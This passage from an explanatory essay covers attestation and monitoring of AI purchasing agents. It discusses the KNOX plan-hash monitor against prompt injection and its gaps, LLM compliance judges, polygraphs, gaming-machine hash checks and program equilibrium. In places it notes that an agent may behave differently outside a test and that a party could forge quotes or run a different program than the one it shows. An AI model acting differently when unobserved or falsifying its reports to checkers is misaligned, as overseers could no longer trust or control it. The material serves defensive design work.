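A monitor also can't make up for a poor policy or false data. *Agenra* (2026) points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The agent can stay within the €5,000 limit and still buy €4,900 of tape that the wholesaler doesn't need. If a compromised directory returns the wrong address, the monitor may follow its rule correctly and still approve a delivery to a thief.

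#### Holding the agent to a plan

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses a stricter monitor, designed for regulators who want to observe AI systems before release. A planning model sees only the user's request and lists, in order, the tool calls that the task should need. A second model carries out the task and reads outside text, which may contain prompt injections. The monitor hashes each call the second model proposes and compares the result with the hash of the next call in the plan. It blocks any call that doesn't match and records both allowed and blocked calls in a log that the TEE attests.

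They tested three models for the second role, with simulated versions of 40 services such as Gmail and Amazon. Comparing hashes blocked every deviation from the plan and no permitted call. The monitor alone missed some forbidden operations that began inside a tool, and stopped only 74 percent of unauthorised system calls. Adding operating system restrictions stopped all of them. The overhead was below 1 percent, excluding overhead from the TEE.

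Enforcement was less reliable for rules that need interpretation. A language model judged whether disclosures by three models complied with privacy law. It caught only 81.8 percent of one model's violations and all of the other two models' violations, but it also blocked 4 to 10 percent of those two models' lawful disclosures. An attestation quote can show which judge made a decision, but not whether the decision was right.

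The strict comparison would be awkward for the purchasing agent because the plan has to contain each call's exact parameters, and the agent doesn't know the price or the seller until it has read the catalogue. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that blocking harmless departures from a plan can make an agent less useful, which they accept for testing. Other designs also reduce usefulness. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, completes 77 percent of the tasks in a standard benchmark, according to *ConfGuard* (2026). For the supplier, a few fixed limits on money and delivery addresses are probably a better compromise.

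The attestation quote in KNOX covers the operating system as it started and the policy for the task, but it doesn't prove that the system installed the restrictions in that policy. Duddu and colleagues suggest measuring the installed restrictions too, but leave this for future work.

### Who decides which agents are acceptable

A list of approved configurations gives power to whoever writes it. Suppose a large marketplace accepts orders only from three commercial agents. The wholesaler runs its own agent with a modified open-weight model, so it can no longer buy there, however well the agent behaves. Even if the marketplace agreed to evaluate other agents, the wholesaler would have to pay for an evaluation of every release, while a large vendor can spread that cost over thousands of customers.

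People had the same argument about personal computers in the early 2000s, when Microsoft and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry alliance, planned to build attestation into them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw a benefit. Its white paper, quoted in Boing Boing's *EFF's Trusted Computing white-paper* (2003), explained that attestation would let other computers avoid sending private data to a machine that an attacker had altered. But critics feared the same check would detect changes the owner had made on purpose.

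Sadeghi and Stüble explained how this could harm competition without anyone intending it. Nobody can evaluate every operating system at every patch level, so a film company that wants to protect its content would probably accept only a few mainstream ones, which would exclude Linux users. A dominant software vendor could also do this deliberately. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative and that some banks already supported only one operating system, but they worried that attestation would make such restrictions impossible to get around.

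One reply is to attest properties rather than a specific configuration, so that any agent with the required properties qualifies. Sadeghi and Stüble list non-discrimination as a requirement, meaning that the checker should be unable to favour a particular configuration or even learn which one is running. This gives whoever certifies the properties the power to decide which agents qualify, so it helps small operators only if they can afford certification and choose between several certifiers.

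Another option is to let owners report whatever configuration they like. That would protect their choice of software, but the supplier would learn nothing from an attestation quote that the wholesaler could falsify. It is more practical to demand attestation only where the risk justifies it. The supplier could require it from agents that buy on credit, but not from those that pay in advance.

#### Web Environment Integrity

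In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar check for the web. A website could ask a visitor's browser for a signed token, usually from the device's operating system, indicating whether the browser and device were trustworthy. The engineers presented it as a way to fight fraud without the invasive tracking that many websites use to recognise genuine visitors. Websites could also have used it to block automated programs.

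9to5Google's *Chrome not proceeding with Web Integrity API* reports that many critics compared the proposal to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music. Moon (2023) wrote on the mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium's technical architecture group that the group had done nothing official about the proposal, contrary to some reports that it had issued a critical opinion. On 2 November 2023, Google abandoned the proposal in favour of a narrower experiment for web content embedded in Android apps.

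Attestation of consumer devices continued in other forms. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes an article in which Thomas Claburn notes that Apple had already introduced Private Access Tokens and that Google offered attestation services for apps. Claburn considered Apple's tokens less worrying because fewer people use its browser. The same reasoning applies to agents. If one small supplier insists on an approved agent, the wholesaler can buy tape elsewhere, but it may have no alternative if a dominant marketplace does the same.

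### Anonymous attestation

Quotes can also make users traceable. If a chip signs all its quotes with the same key, two suppliers can compare their records and find that they deal with the same machine, even if the agent gives each supplier a different identifier.

The Trusted Computing Group's early solution was a privacy authority, which checked that a chip was genuine and then certified a new key for it under a pseudonym. Suppliers saw only the pseudonym, but the authority could link it to the chip. In October 2003, the group's version 1.2 specification added Direct Anonymous Attestation, which doesn't need a privacy authority. The chip receives a credential once, and later uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid one without revealing which. Sadeghi and Stüble describe the effect as an unlimited number of pseudonyms.

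This hides the chip but not the software. If only the wholesaler runs an agent with the manifest root 90, every quote with that root identifies the wholesaler, whichever chip signed it. An exact list of versions can also help an attacker look for known flaws. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore suggest combining anonymous signatures with property-based attestation, so that the supplier learns only that some genuine machine runs software with the required property.

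Anonymity makes stolen keys more dangerous. Somebody who extracts the key from one chip could pretend to run a thousand machines, and the supplier couldn't tell that all the quotes came from the same key. As a compromise, the chip can use a different pseudonym for each supplier and keep using the same one with that supplier. Each supplier can then count machines and block one that misbehaves, but two suppliers can't use the pseudonyms to match their records.

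## Why people cannot be attested as software can

If the wholesaler employed a human buyer instead of running a purchasing agent, the supplier would have the same three questions about her and could answer two of them in familiar ways. Her name identifies her, and her passport number does so more reliably, because thousands of people may share a name. Her handwritten signature authenticates her, as does a digital signature made with her own key. Her face can be used for either purpose. A guard who compares it with a passport photograph authenticates her, while a camera system that searches a database for a match identifies her.

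The third question is what she is "running". The supplier can get a quote that covers the agent's model, policy and tools. The equivalent for the buyer would be evidence of all the rules she will act by, including what she does when a seller offers her a free holiday. Employers, courts and regulators have wanted such evidence for centuries and have several methods that supply a small part of it.

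### Licences, medical tests, oaths and examinations

A professional licence is an authority's statement that the holder completed certain training and hasn't been struck off since. It is more like a signed statement about software than like attestation, because the authority assessed the person years ago. A pharmacist's licence is good evidence that she once knew which drugs are dangerous to combine, but it doesn't show whether she will check for those combinations this afternoon.

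A medical or drug test comes closer to software attestation, since a laboratory measures the body directly instead of relying on what the person claims. But a clean drug test shows only that certain substances were below certain levels when the person gave the sample. This is a bit like hashing one file out of several thousand, because everything else goes unchecked, including whether a company's buyer takes bribes.

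An oath commits a person to a rule, such as telling the truth in court, but it gives no evidence that they will follow it, since honest witnesses and liars say the same words. The oath may still affect what they do, because lying under oath is a crime. The equivalent for an agent would be for a wholesaler to send the supplier its spending policy and threaten to punish the runtime for ignoring it.

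A supervised examination is the best of these methods for learning about behaviour. The examiner checks the candidate's identity, keeps helpers away and watches the work. But a driver who stops at every red light with an examiner in the car may not do so alone, and an AI agent may also behave differently outside a test. The supplier can at least confirm that the agent that placed the order has the configuration that was tested, whereas nobody can confirm that a driver still has the habits she showed in her 2015 test.

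### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning, and an examiner infers from the changes whether the person is answering truthfully. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the research, mainly to assess whether polygraphs work for screening employees.

A National Research Council committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, and described the evidence overall as "scanty and scientifically weak". Among people untrained in beating the test, polygraphs distinguished lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection". The committee thought even these results were almost certainly too favourable, partly because most came from mock crimes in a laboratory. Screening is harder still, since the examiner has no particular incident to ask about.

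It also calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research supports:

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

At the more sensitive setting, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. A hash check doesn't require this choice. If ten of 10,000 machines had altered software and the measurements were sound, the check would flag exactly those ten.

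The polygraph does badly because the reactions it measures have causes other than lying. Fear of not being believed produces much the same reactions, and the committee cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars are expected to. People can also alter all of these reactions by conscious effort, although it isn't known how well this works against an examiner who is looking for it.

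Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't attest the buyer. She could say truthfully that she intends to respect the €5,000 limit and then change her mind next month. She also couldn't list the rules she has never had to think about, such as how she would respond to an offer nobody has made yet. The committee saw a related problem in testing job applicants, where the examiner has to infer future behaviour from past behaviour that may be quite different.

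### A bingo machine and a bingo caller

Gambling machines are a much closer match for attested software than people are. The NIGC's *Minimum Technical Standards for Class II Gaming Systems and Equipment*, issued in 2012 by the US regulator of gambling on tribal land, covers electronic bingo and similar games. Its requirements include almost everything that attestation relies on. A human bingo caller couldn't meet any of them:

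| What a checker needs | Bingo machine | Bingo caller |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy to test beforehand | The machine must be identical to a prototype that a laboratory has tested | There is only one of her |
| A complete specification | The software must follow constant rules, with no undisclosed changes | She can't write down everything that affects her decisions, and nobody can read it from her brain |
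| A measurement that the subject can't influence | The manufacturer must supply a way to verify the software, such as a hash | The evidence is what she says, or reactions that she can partly control |
| A return to a known state | After an interruption, the software must be able to return to a known state and must detect any change to itself | She wakes up with yesterday's memories and this month's debts |

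The ability to make copies is probably the most important of these. A laboratory can test one machine and apply the result to a thousand copies of it. The wholesaler can't try out a copy of its buyer on 1,000 orders before hiring her. It could give her 1,000 practice orders, but she would remember them and the test would change her, whereas a machine can start every test from the same state.

The purchasing agent is somewhere between the bingo machine and the caller. Each game of electronic bingo is random, but a laboratory can calculate from the rules how much the machine will pay out on average, and the NIGC requires it to calculate or verify such figures where they apply. An auditor can only estimate the agent's rate of bad orders by testing it. The agent's weights specify it completely, and anyone with the file can run them, but nobody can read them. After a year of orders, the agent's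 memory also makes it a little more like the caller, because the wholesaler could return it to a known state only by erasing everything it has learned about suppliers.

Gambling regulators also face the problem of a machine that reports on itself. *GAT* (Toms, 2023), a white paper from the test laboratory GLI, describes how an inspector plugs a laptop into a slot machine and has the slot machine hash its own software. The inspector then compares the result with the hash the laboratory recorded when it certified the game. The older method is to switch the machine off, open it and take out the storage medium, which is slow and may damage it.

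Some regulators ask whether a hacker could program the machine to return the correct hash. Toms replies that the hashing code is part of the software, which somebody verified before installing it. This isn't a good answer, because the inspector wants to know whether anyone has changed the software since then. His other suggestion, to keep checking machines externally when they come out of service, is much better. Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, requires that an independent device or software be able to authenticate the critical software on a slot machine server.

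The AGCO also requires gaming devices to send hashes or CRCs of their critical software to a monitoring system on request, which is close to remote attestation. A CRC is a short checksum that catches accidental errors, but unlike with a good cryptographic hash, it is easy to alter software deliberately and keep the same CRC. A casino inspector who doubts the reported values can open the cabinet, but the supplier can't open the wholesaler's server, so it needs hardware that the wholesaler can't program to report false values.

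### What a body provides

People have an advantage of their own, which is that their bodies are hard to copy. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, compare people and AI agents in four respects:

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A living body | Weights, architecture, a prompt and credentials, all of which can change |
| Persistence | Continuous over time | The model lasts, but the working context often resets |
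| Verifiability | Stable features such as fingerprints | No stable pattern of behaviour, since the same input can produce different outputs |
| Legal standing | Rights of their own | None; a person or organisation delegates an identity to the agent |

Authentication of people ultimately relies on something a person is, has or knows, all tied to one body. Someone who wants to pose as 500 people with 500 sets of fingerprints has to recruit 500 people. An agent has no fingerprint, and an operator with enough computers can start 500 copies of it with the same credential.

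Otsuka and colleagues conclude that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles, not extended from those for people. Their comparison of people and agents doesn't quite support this. In the row on verifiability, they compare a person's body with an agent's behaviour, but a person's behaviour isn't stable either, and the hash of a model's weights is at least as stable as a fingerprint. If we compare like with like, people are easy to authenticate and very hard to attest, while agents are nearly the reverse. Much of both differences arises because an agent can be copied exactly, which lets an auditor test it in advance but also lets a stranger run the same agent.

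A key designed never to leave its chip ties one running copy of an agent to that chip, somewhat as a person is tied to a body, as long as no one extracts the key.

Having a body also helps explain how people manage without attestation. If the buyer takes bribes, she can lose her job or go to prison, and she can't easily start again as somebody else. These risks give her a reason to behave well even though nobody can inspect the rules she follows. Deleting an AI purchasing agent punishes nobody, so the supplier has to threaten the wholesaler instead.

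### Brain scans and honest faces

Better instruments might narrow the gap. In 2003, the National Research Council listed measurements of brain activity among the possible alternatives to the polygraph. It found that some alternatives showed promise but none had outperformed the polygraph, though that assessment is now more than twenty years old. A scanner could measure the buyer independently of her own account, but some of the difficulty would remain with any scanner. Her brain changes whenever she learns something, so this morning's scan wouldn't match this afternoon's, and there is no approved brain to compare it with. An employer could test her as an auditor tests an agent only with a scan detailed enough to make a working copy of her brain, and no existing technology can produce such a scan.

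Ordinary conversation provides some evidence of a person's honesty. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people keep promises they would gain by breaking, and that these emotions show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. If he is right, others can recognise an honest person and choose them as a partner.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, re-examined an experiment that Frank published with two colleagues in 1993. Groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Two players who cooperated got $2 each, and two who defected got $1 each. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem friendly. The players nevertheless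 predicted each other's choices better than chance.

The first attempt by Sparks and colleagues to repeat this, with 60 participants, found no such ability. They then ran two more studies and combined all six available, and the combined data, about 1,370 predictions, supported the original finding. The participants were students, and some in the later studies may already have known each other. People do seem to give off a real signal of what they are about to do. But better-than-chance prediction is much weaker evidence than an attestation quote, and the predictions concerned only one choice, made a few minutes later.

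### Program equilibrium

If each side could see exactly how the other would decide, they could reach agreements that are otherwise unstable. Suppose the purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent trade once and will never meet again. The supplier chooses whether to ship good tape or rubbish, and at the same moment the wholesaler chooses whether to pay with real money or a worthless voucher. With the same payoffs as in Frank's experiment, and the wholesaler's given first, the game is:

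| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Wholesaler is honest** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Wholesaler cheats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The wholesaler does better by cheating whatever the supplier does, because 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the supplier. So both cheat and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had been honest.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having the players submit programs. A shared computer runs both, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One program that either player could submit is:

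*If the other program's text is identical to mine, be honest. Otherwise, cheat.*

Suppose the supplier submits this matching program. The wholesaler's options include:

| Wholesaler submits | Wholesaler's move | Supplier's move | Wholesaler gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same matching program | Honest | Honest | 2 |
| "Always cheat" | Cheat | Cheat | 1 |
| "Always be honest" | Honest | Cheat | 0 |

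If the wholesaler submits any text other than the matching program, the supplier's program cheats and the wholesaler gets at most 1. So the wholesaler does best to submit the matching program too. The same reasoning applies to the supplier, so neither can gain by changing its program alone, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players are honest even though they play only once, with no reputation at stake and no court to appeal to.

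When a person says "I'll be honest if you will", the listener has to take her word for it, but a program can contain that condition as an instruction that the other side can read. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

Readable programs don't guarantee a good outcome. If both players submit "always cheat", neither can gain by switching, so that is an equilibrium as well. Tennenholtz also proves a general theorem. Any combination of strategies, including random ones, can be the result of a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least their threat point, the most they can secure when everyone else tries to hold them down. In this game the threat point is 1. The two sides could therefore settle on a program under which the supplier is always honest and the wholesaler cheats 40 percent of the time:

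wholesaler: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

supplier: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

The supplier would get only 1.2, while the wholesaler would get 2.4. But if the supplier submitted anything else, the wholesaler's program would cheat every time, leaving the supplier with at most 1. A wholesaler with more bargaining power might insist on such a deal.

#### Identical behaviour in different words

The matching program is fragile. If the wholesaler's programmer leaves an extra space at the end of a line, the texts differ, both programs cheat, and each side gets 1. Two companies that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly fail to match, and a harmless update on one side would end the cooperation until the other side installed it too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

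One fix is to look at what the other program does instead of its text. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 percent, each simulation in the chain has a 5 percent chance of simply answering "honest" without starting another, so the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. Every program further up the chain copies that answer, and both sides end up honest. A wholesaler that submitted "always cheat" would get

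0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10

which is still much less than 2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. An extra space no longer matters, because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, programs that work by simulation treat two opponents that act the same in the same way.

Simulating the purchasing agent requires more information than comparing texts, though. The supplier would need the agent's weights, memory and secret prompt, whereas a comparison needs only a hash of the wholesaler's program. A sensible compromise would be to put the conditional rule in a small program outside the model, which both sides could publish and run.

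#### The program shown and the program run

In all these results, the program that the other side reads is the one that makes the choice. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this by receiving both programs and running them. The wholesaler and the supplier have no such computer, so reading the wholesaler's program gives the supplier no more assurance than a promise would. The wholesaler could send the text of the matching program, run "always cheat" on its own server, and collect 3 while the supplier gets nothing.

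Attestation could replace the shared computer. Each side would run its program in a TEE and send the other a quote tied to their connection, and the rule would become "be honest if the hash in your quote matches the hash in mine". The two sides could also load both programs into a single TEE and each check the TEE's quote before starting. In either case, a wholesaler that could forge a quote would again collect 3.

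The program's choice must also take effect. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the one that carries out the moves. If the attested program chooses to pay but an employee at the wholesaler then cancels the transfer, the supplier is not paid, even though it correctly verified an honest program. The program would need sole control of the payment, just as the monitor that enforces the spending limit needs sole control of the signing key.
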